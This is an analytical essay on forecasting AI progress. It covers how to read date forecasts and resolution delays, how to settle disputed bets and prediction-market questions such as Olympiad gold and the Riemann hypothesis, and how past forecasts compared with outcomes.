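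A forecast of when something will happen also gives a probability for every deadline. The Metaculus forecast for an independent AI solution had a median of December 2035, with a 26.5% probability before 2030 and 75% before August 2045. Straight lines between these points give about 30% by the end of 2030 and 63% by the end of 2040. Both are slightly higher than LEAP's medians, even though Metaculus's conditions are stricter. The two forecasts came from different people, and only 17 contributed to the one on Metaculus, so the mismatch isn't the contradiction it would be if one person had made both.

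LEAP's dates for AGI are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so a forecaster has to multiply each probability by the 80% chance that it will. Forgetting to do so is probably the easiest mistake to make with a date forecast.

### Allowing for delays

A deadline can apply to when an AI system produces a result, when its developers announce it, when other people check it, or when an institution recognises it. The Riemann proof passed its Lean checks in about a day, but Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and any prize. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that people solved before AI, the award came more than seven years after publication.

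LEAP's resolution criteria require "credible reports" from Clay that a solution has been found. This could mean any public statement by Clay or only its formal acceptance of a solution, and the difference has a large effect on the probabilities for early deadlines. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, assumed formal acceptance. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a yes by the end of 2027 would then require someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

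His forecasts imply a very different pattern of yearly chances from the panel's:

| Period | Yearly chance, median expert | Yearly chance, Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to end of 2027 | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 6.7% | 10% |

Mayland's figures make sense if he allowed for the delay from Clay's two-year rule. Almost no solution can count at first, but those from 2026 and 2027 later begin to qualify, along with some that come after. He was also impressed by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The median expert's yearly chance is slightly higher before 2028 than just after it, which is hard to explain if most of the panel had the rule in mind. Many people with low forecasts did mention it, and some thought it made even 2030 almost impossible. But others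 seem to have been forecasting only when a problem would be solved.

To include a fixed delay, subtract it from the time available. Suppose the yearly chance that someone publishes an AI-assisted solution is 4.1%, beginning in September 2025. The chance that a solution is not only published but also recognised by each deadline is then:

| Deadline | No delay | Two-year delay | Seven-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
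| End of 2027 | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| End of 2040 | 47% | 43% | 29% |

The same two-year delay removes most of the probability for the 2027 deadline but less than a tenth of the probability for the 2040 deadline. Small procedural details therefore matter most for questions with short deadlines. A forecaster who means 20% by 2030 with a two-year delay must expect about a 6.5% chance of a solution each year, because only solutions found in the first three and a third years can count.

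Real delays vary, so it is better to average the probabilities for several possible delays than to subtract a single delay. If a forecaster thinks two years and seven years are equally likely, the chance of recognition by the end of 2040 is about 36%, the average of 43% and 29%. Using the average delay of four and a half years also gives 36%, but the two methods give different results for 2030. Averaging 13% and 0% gives 6.5%, while a delay of four and a half years leaves only ten months and gives 3.4%. When a deadline is close, most of the probability comes from cases where everything goes unusually fast.

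An author may never reveal an AI's role in a novel, and a company may never publish a result that would help its competitors. In such cases disclosure is a separate condition, so the forecaster should multiply by its probability as well as shorten the time to allow for delay.

A question writer can remove much of this effect by setting separate deadlines for the achievement and the evidence. "Solved by the end of 2030, with confirmation by the end of 2033" would restore the full 20% if confirmation always took two years. If confirmation took seven years, as it did for the Poincaré conjecture, only solutions published by the end of 2026 would count, and the probability would be about 5%.

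## Deciding whether a question has resolved

When a deadline passes, someone still has to compare what happened with what the author wrote, often while people with money or pride at stake argue for one answer. A resolver can work in this order:

1. Freeze the evidence. Save copies of whatever was public by the deadline, and ignore later material unless the criteria allow it.
2. Split the criteria into clauses and test each one separately.
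3. Where a clause has two reasonable readings, look for a clarification that the author published before anyone knew the outcome.
4. If there is none, choose between a strict reading, the author's intent and annulment.
5. Publish the decision with reasons, and invite objections before paying anyone.

A clause is easiest to skip when the result is impressive. If experts accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within days, it would still fail any clause that requires a journal article or a Clay prize.

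Clarifications are fairest when they come early. Metaculus may clarify an open question if it opened recently, if its criteria conflict, or if the new wording adds detail without changing the meaning much. People who complain about an ambiguity only after the question closes need stronger evidence. On prediction markets, however, traders can have a reason not to ask for clarification early. A trader in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* points out that if you ask the creator about an unusual reading and the creator confirms it, somebody else will probably see the answer first and take your profit.

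### Strict reading, intent or annulment

Suppose a question is whether AI will "solve" a famous problem by the end of the year, and in December an AI produces a correct proof that no journal has published. One forecaster thought a checked proof would be enough and said 90%. Another thought "solve" meant publication and said 20%. Their Brier scores depend on the resolver:

| Decision | Forecaster who said 90% | Forecaster who said 20% |
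|---|---|---|
| Strict reading: no | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Author's intent: yes | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Annulment | No score | No score |

Both forecasters may have judged the mathematics perfectly well, and one of them gets a terrible score for misreading a verb.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the text wherever it can. This rewards careful readers, but the official answer can depend on a technicality. A reader of *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* thinks this is fairly common on Metaculus, and would sometimes prefer a less literal reading. Following the question author's intent keeps the answer closer to what people wanted to know, but forecasters then have to guess what the author meant. An author who has also bet on the question may recall that intent in a way that favors the bet.

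Metaculus does not score questions that it annuls or resolves as "ambiguous". It resolves a question as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't say how to treat them. When a question is annulled, forecasters who deserved a bad score avoid one, and those who read the question correctly lose their reward.

How the resolver treats borderline cases also affects the forecast while the question is open. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a clear yes, a 50% chance of a clear no and a 20% chance of a case that meets the intent of the question but not the letter. The right forecast is 30% if the resolver reads the question strictly and 50% if the resolver follows the intent. If the resolver annuls every such case, it is 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8), since only the clear cases count. Some Manifold traders prefer to settle a disputed market at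 a percentage, so that a yes share pays, say, 60% of its full value. This divides the loss between the two sides, but somebody still has to choose the percentage.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its experimental language model had solved five of the six, working in ordinary prose and within the time limit.

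Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and agreed on 35 points out of 42, according to the company's *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, while the Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes five problems as just enough for gold, so a stricter marker could have denied OpenAI the medal by deducting a single point. Some people objected that OpenAI had announced its result too soon and taken attention from the students, whereas Google waited until the following Monday. This complaint is fair, but it concerns manners, so a resolver should ignore it.

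The best-known bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was made for credibility rather than money, between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would improve. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of gold by 2025 below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

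Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long list of clarifications under Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the main market on the bet. They anticipated most of the later arguments:

- On grading, he expected a company to mark its own work and would accept the verdict "as long as it looks defensible".
- On partial credit, only fully correct answers would count, though he did not want to quibble over six points or seven.
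- On time, the system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. Google's 2024 system would have failed this, since it took up to three days on some problems, as the programmer Willison notes.
- On preparation, the developers had to build the system before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. Google had given its model some general hints about Olympiad problems, which is allowed if it wrote them beforehand.

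On these terms the answer was yes, and Google's officially graded result would have been enough without OpenAI's. But the market would resolve yes "if either Eliezer or Paul acknowledge" success, so traders were partly predicting what two people would say. One trader had worried that one of them would admit defeat on the letter but claim to be right in spirit. Christiano pointed out another problem, which was that Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability "existing by end of 2025", and that could include an attempt made months after the contest. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, the market would probably resolve yes even though Christiano had been predicting something narrower. The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and Manifold lists the market as resolved on 9 December, more than four months later.

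Other questions about the same contest had different deciding clauses:

| Question | Deciding clause | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Either bettor acknowledges success | 93% after OpenAI's announcement, resolved in December |
| Manifold, public models | "Publicly accessible" before the contest | Resolved no on 29 July |
| Polymarket | Two outside competitions are the source | A no share cost 99.9 cents in late trading |
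| Metaculus | "Open-source AI" | Still open in November 2025, with a median of August 2026 |

Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* is the most awkward case. Under the first sentence of its rules, the market resolves yes if "any AI gets a gold medal", which seems to describe what happened. But the rules then list the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics as the source for the resolution, and the Grand Challenge required developers to release their system as open source before the contest. Yudkowsky called that condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" in 2021, while working out his own prediction. Someone who bought yes after reading only the first sentence would have lost nearly everything. Before the contest, a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* noticed that real-money markets stood at about 30% and Manifold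 at about 70%, and another guessed that the open-source requirement was the reason.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) at least puts the condition in its title.

The market on public models came closest to a real dispute. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved as no nine days after the contest, because an independent test by the site MathArena had found no public model close to gold. A trader pointed to a new paper in which an older public model did much better with clever prompting, and asked the market's creator for more time. He refused, arguing that once the solutions are online, researchers can nudge a model towards them without meaning to. His extreme example was giving the model the solution and asking it to repeat it.

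I think he was right, for the reason given in the first step of the procedure. Evidence about an exam gets worse as the answers spread, so waiting would have made the decision less reliable. He also offered a good test of his judgment. If the same models, given the same prompts, reached or came close to gold on the 2026 problems, he would pay everyone who had bet on yes twice what they would have won.

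Some contest questions accept results on problems from past contests. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked about the computing Olympiad, and Metaculus resolved the question as 3 February 2025. That contest takes place in summer, so the accepted result must have been on problems from an earlier year.

A concession by the loser avoids most arguments over whether a question has resolved. In March 2025 Daniel Litt bet that AI would not be able to write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics journal within five years. By August 2026 he had conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. An early concession is convincing evidence because the loser has reason to keep arguing. However, this method works only if the loser is honest, and a question with hundreds of forecasters has no single loser who could concede.

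### Scott Alexander's early victory

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) complains that prediction markets are always "gaming resolution criteria". He had learned how hard criteria are to apply from his own bet on whether image generators would learn to combine objects correctly.

In June 2022 Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts, such as an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three or more prompts, at least one image had "the scene correct in every particular". The writer Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement.

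That September Alexander published a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on results from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not draw people, so the prompts used robots. He thought three of the five scenes were right. Many readers disagreed about the details, and professional data labellers at Surge AI looked at the pictures and sided with the readers. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait. In July 2025 he announced that he had won after all, with images from ChatGPT, and this time Gwern agreed.

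The early claim failed on three clauses. The test date was still almost three years away, robots had replaced the people, and a scene that was nearly right did not satisfy "every particular". The date mattered least, since a model that passed in 2022 would have made a pass in 2025 almost certain. Replacing people with robots was more serious because it changed the test after the bet had begun. The change may not have affected the difficulty, but Vitor should have had a say in it.

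Alexander's main mistake was to judge "every particular" himself. He wanted to win, and he had already named someone else to judge.

The criteria were also more lenient than they sound. A model that gets only 7% of its images right has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.93¹⁰), so it would pass at least three of the five prompts slightly more than half the time. A resolver has to accept such a win, even though few people would say that a model that fails 93% of the time has mastered the skill.

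### A Turing test without a contest

Metaculus has a long-running question about when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI. The system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
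- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten such exams in training;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest, last held in 2019. Nobody ever won its silver prize, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation.

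The question can still be resolved even though the contest has ended. Metaculus normally replaces a defunct source with a "functional equivalent", and the words "of the type" suggest that the author wanted a standard of difficulty rather than a win in that particular contest. But the resolver now has to choose the judges and the length of the conversations, as the organisers used to. A model that fools members of the public for five minutes might not fool an expert for half an hour. It would be best to publish the replacement test now, before a company announces that its model has passed a test of this kind.

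The clause about the SAT could cause more trouble. It was a sensible way to stop a program from memorising exams, but language models now train on a large part of the internet, which surely contains more than ten SAT exams. On a strict reading, the strongest systems could fail because their training data includes too many exams. If the author wanted to exclude memorised answers, a newly written exam would do that better.

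The four achievements must also belong to one "unified" system, which Metaculus says could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. A critic pointed out in 2025 that a company could probably meet the wording by training a single network on just these four tasks, without building anything general, but nobody seemed to have tried. Forecasting a date for this question therefore partly means forecasting when someone will care enough to run all four tests.

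Another Metaculus question has a similar problem. It requires an AI that could build a programming system able to write a speech-recognition program "from scratch". Some forecasters thought coding models could already do this with standard designs and public data, while others seem to have taken "from scratch" to mean that the AI must invent a new design. If both groups keep forecasting, their median isn't a forecast of either event, and annulling the question may be the only fair outcome.

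### Why a 99% question stays open

In October 2024, 397 forecasters put Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, which has a deadline of 2030, at 99%. The question was still open in December, with 402 forecasters and the same probability. Barnett had based it on a challenge from Gary Marcus, who predicted in 2022 that in 2029 AI would not be able to answer questions about a novel's plot, characters and motivations in a way that went "beyond the literal text".

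A forecast of 99% can mean that people expect the event soon, or that they think it has already happened and are waiting for the question to be resolved. The second seems likelier here. The question's title describes an ability rather than an event, and it sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". To resolve it, someone would have to choose a novel the model had never seen, write probing questions and mark the answers. That takes far longer than the 15 minutes or so that Metaculus allows for resolving a normal question, and there was no hurry because the deadline was years away.

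Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* has a clearer plan. Its creator, not Marcus, will decide the result by testing an AI on the full text of a novel published after its training. But he hadn't run the test by April 2025, when the price was 96%. Earlier, a trader had argued against yes by posting a story that ChatGPT misunderstood. In it, patients in a mental hospital chant "10" until a passer-by looks through the fence and gets poked in the eye, then they chant "11". In 2025 someone gave the same story to DeepSeek R1, which correctly explained that the patients were counting their victims. That supports yes, though a story of a few lines is poor evidence about novels.

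Even the gap between 96% and 99% may mean little. A yes share bought at 96 pays 100 at the end of 2029, a return of less than 1% a year, so traders can earn more elsewhere than by correcting the price.

For a question like this, the resolver should either run the test or say publicly what evidence would be enough. Leaving the question open does not hurt the forecasters much, but it hides when AI acquired the ability, which was probably the most interesting thing to learn.

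### Ten tasks in one bet

A bundled bet depends on how many milestones from a list AI reaches. Marcus's challenge began as one, when he offered to bet Elon Musk that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029. Musk did not take it up. Marcus and Brundage reused four of the tasks in their December 2024 bet and dropped the fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on advances in robotics.

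They describe four of their ten tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as close to the limit of human ability. The order of the list suggests this grouping:

| Level | Tasks | Words the judges must interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game | "Reliably", "engaging", "master the basics" |
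| Experts | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | "Persuasive", "bug-free" |
| Best humans | Write books; write screenplays; make scientific discoveries; turn published proofs into formal ones | "Pulitzer-caliber", "Oscar-caliber", "Nobel-caliber", "paradigm-shifting" |

The two men amended the obituary task to require the length and quality of obituaries in the *New York Times*, so a judge can compare an AI's obituary with a real one. They gave no such standard for "Pulitzer-caliber", which could mean good enough to win, good enough to be a finalist, or about as good as an average past winner, and past winners vary a lot. The Pulitzer task also covers both fiction and non-fiction, so an AI that met the standard only in fiction would fail.

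Other people have interpreted the same tasks. The creator of Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* added "reasonably" because he thought "bug-free" was silly and untestable. For the task on proofs, Manifold requires success on at least 75% of the proofs posted in 2029 in the mathematics sections of a large preprint site, whereas Marcus and Brundage's bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. A system with an independent 75% chance of success on each paper would get all 20 right only 0.3% of the time. The bet's papers should be easier because they must rely only on results already in formal libraries, but a system could still pass one test and fail the other.

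Brundage wins the bet only if AI completes eight of the ten tasks, and three of the ten mention a prize. He therefore loses if the judges decide that no AI work is of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre, even if AI completes the other seven tasks perfectly. If the threshold were seven, he could win without any of the three.

The threshold also changes the odds in a way that depends on how closely the tasks are related. Suppose AI has a 90% chance on each of the six easier tasks and a 40% chance on each of the four hardest:

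| Tasks required | Brundage wins, if all tasks are independent | Brundage wins, if the four hardest succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 89% | 72% |
| 7 | 67% | 40% |
| 8 | 34% | 39% |
| 9 | 10% | 35% |
| 10 | 1% | 21% |

If the tasks are independent, moving the threshold from seven to nine turns a likely win into a likely loss. If one advance would let a model do all four of the hardest tasks, the change barely matters. The truth is probably in between, since a model that writes great novels can probably write great screenplays, but might not make great discoveries.

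In 2025 Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of that year, and said he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct, finding that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not pass four of the ten. Brundage still expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

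The results of 2026 help Brundage most on the proofs. AI systems have produced Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes result and Fermat's Last Theorem, which are much harder than most papers a judge might choose. The Bun port is weaker evidence for the coding task than its size suggests, because Claude was translating an existing program and the bet requires code written from a description or a conversation. For the task on Nobel-calibre discoveries, the judges would first have to decide whether mathematics is a science, and then whether OpenAI's mathematicians had "little or no" involvement. If they say yes to both, Brundage can lose the books and the screenplays and still win the bet, but only if he wins every other task.

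## How earlier forecasts compare with what happened

Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and on benchmarks, sometimes badly. They did better in 2025, when the deadline was only a year away. Forecasters and several company leaders have also expected some milestones too soon. Tallying results before all the deadlines have passed makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they were, so each result depends on which questions it includes.

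### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

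By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four outcomes in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
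| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave the four outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. Better language models contributed to all four, so the outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000.

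Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

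The two groups were about equally accurate overall, while a sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

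This result is less bad than it sounds, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. A trend line drawn in 2022 still might not have predicted Olympiad gold, since no AI had won a medal of any colour by then.

### Benchmark scores and other measures

Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU before the tournament. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from the forecasting company Hypermind. A year later the true scores were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, as he recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Steinhardt had underestimated progress too, so he registered his own forecasts for the following year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), his forecasts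 and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while those of Hypermind's superforecasters were still too low by the widest margin.

These contests and the 2022 tournament share two benchmarks, so they aren't independent evidence. A broader test is the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which had 111 questions and prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Prieto checked where each true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, about a tenth of the true values should fall in each tenth of the distribution. He found no sign of bias across the 69 questions as a whole.

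The crowd's errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new papers on AI topics. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could be chance.

Prieto is cautious about concluding that AI improves quickly on tests while the rest of the world lags behind, because some of the measures other than tests have little to do with AI progress. One set of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another measure, the number of papers in a six-month period, may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

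The crowd was also not very accurate. Prieto used a log score, which is higher when a forecaster puts more probability near the true value and zero when they spread it evenly over the whole range. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of its forecasts were no better than an even spread. Neither the number of forecasters nor the time until a question resolved made a measurable difference to the score. AI questions may be harder than others, or forecasters may have put less effort into them.

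### One year ahead

For 2025 there is a survey in which every question had the same deadline. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes its design. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI published the final results:

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
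| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

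The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right, but only because of how many people happened to answer before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. OpenAI reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it.

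The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. Some aimed too high because they reasoned from o3's reported score of about 72%. AI Digest did not count that score because the model had five attempts at each problem, which broke the question's rules.

The largest error was in the revenue forecasts. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. This explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold. Prieto's data show the opposite pattern, in which economic measures were the ones that fell short of forecasts.

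The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three questions resolved yes. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was not scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April. AI Digest had expected to cancel the chemical and biological question for a similar reason, but later found a way to resolve it.

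Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Ideally, 80% of those ranges would have contained it. The actual share was between 58% for revenue and 87% for SWE-Bench Verified, which is respectable for people who mostly came from a newsletter and social media. However, half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they may not represent forecasters in general. Those who expected this later did slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference could easily be chance.

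Ajeya Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for revenue.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Very few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. In July the central date on Metaculus was in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz. It was still 2035 a few days before Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. Häggström (2026) points out in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement.

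A strong hint of the proof came on 6 October, when OpenAI confined the zeros of the zeta function to a narrower strip. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) says this result already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. One reader of his blog had bet a penny that someone would settle the hypothesis by the end of 2027.

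Small markets were sceptical too. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of no proof at 86%. That forecast is less wrong than it looks, because the market required publication in a prestigious journal. In mid-December 2025, traders on another market, *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis*, put the chance that an AI would write out a proof by the end of the year, even one found by a human, at 1%. They were right, but the forecast covered only two weeks, so it is almost no evidence of what forecasters expected for 2026.

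A forecast with a central date of 2035 allows for a proof in 2026. If the yearly chance of a proof were constant, a central date nine years away would imply a 7% chance in the first year, and one 19 years away would imply about 4%. Events this unlikely do happen, but the forecast was still a poor guide for anyone who planned around the date itself.

The Metaculus date also mixed current opinions with old ones, because many people enter a forecast and don't return to it for months. Suppose 60 people entered dates in the spring, spread evenly between 2035 and 2055, and 40 people have entered dates since October, spread evenly between 2027 and 2035. The median of the recent entries is 2031, but the median of all 100 is 2038. If 40 more people arrive who think like the recent group, the overall median drops to 2034, although nobody has changed their mind.

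A site can reduce the effect of stale entries by giving recent ones more weight or showing their median separately. Mowshowitz thinks active forecasters expected a proof somewhat before 2035, but much later than 2026. Stale entries therefore explain some, but not most, of the error.

### When the question is a clue

Claude gave the most confident forecast. It put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". The forecaster Peter Wildeford posted the exchange after the announcement.

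Even the Metaculus crowd's median of 2035 implies, at a constant rate, about a 0.8% chance in 40 days, which is 17 times Claude's figure and above the limit that Claude considered reasonable. AI models now do well on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, so one bad forecast doesn't show that Claude is a bad forecaster in general.

Claude's biggest mistake, which it recognised afterwards, was not treating the question itself as evidence. People rarely ask whether a 160-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days, but they are much more likely to ask if they have just heard that it has been solved. If that makes them 200 times as likely to ask, odds of 1 to 1,999 become 200 to 1,999, and the probability rises from 0.05% to about 9%. The factor of 200 is invented, but any large factor would have made 0.05% indefensible. A model with access to the news should have searched it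 before calculating.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version of the same clue. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040, and promises to mark your answer at once, the answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet mark it as no. Researchers accidentally create this situation when they test AI forecasters on questions that have already resolved. At least 3.8% of the questions in one such collection, and at least 10% in another, had resolved before their deadline and revealed their answers in this way. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if the tester could have confirmed any of its possible answers by the date of the test.

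### P versus NP after the proof

Before the Riemann proof, a Kalshi market gave about a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028. A week later the price was above 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

Some increase was clearly justified, because a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is more likely to succeed at other famous problems, and forecasters had just learned that their estimates of how long such problems take were unreliable. But the two problems belong to different fields, and success on one doesn't show how hard the other is.

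The prices also imply an odd drop in the daily chance of a solution after 2026. Traders gave a 16% chance that the problem would be solved in the roughly 37 days left in 2026. If the chance before 2028 was 50%, then the chance of a solution during 2027, assuming none came earlier, was 40% (0.34 ÷ 0.84). The daily chance was therefore about three times as high for the rest of 2026 as for 2027. This would make sense if traders thought that a company already had a proof and was about to release it. Otherwise the daily chance should rise as AI improves. Mowshowitz considers the 16% too high and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 too low.

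### Milestones that people expected too early

Some of the boldest recent forecasts instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

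The clearest miss was on SWE-Bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value also reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, though its revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. The 65% average pace depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so giving every prediction equal weight raises the average to 75%.

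The group's original model, run at the scenario's speed, implied that the 80% time horizon would be about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026. That is more than ten times what METR's recent results suggest.

Individual experts have also overestimated progress. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer of the 2025 survey expected the best FrontierMath score to clearly pass 50% by December, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. The best score was 40.7%. He had given too much weight to the jump in scores when o3 appeared.

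Company leaders' predictions have fared worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker, had settled five of its 12 predictions by August 2026. The only hit was Olympiad gold. Three of the four misses were predictions by company leaders about 2025:

- Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year.
- Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code.
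- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI agents would join the workforce.

One hit in five is a poor record, but it is weak evidence of how accurate these people usually are, because the tracker deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are the most likely to be wrong. Two of the three are also hard to judge. Altman's sets no threshold for joining the workforce, so someone could argue that a coding agent had done so by 2025. Amodei's has a number but needs a rule about whose code counts. A miss also means only that AI did not reach the milestone by the deadline, and it may still do so a year late.

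Predictions for 2026 are harder to grade because some have no deadline and others haven't reached theirs. Amodei's prediction that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026" gives an earliest date but no deadline, and the deadline for Anthropic's own prediction is still some months away.

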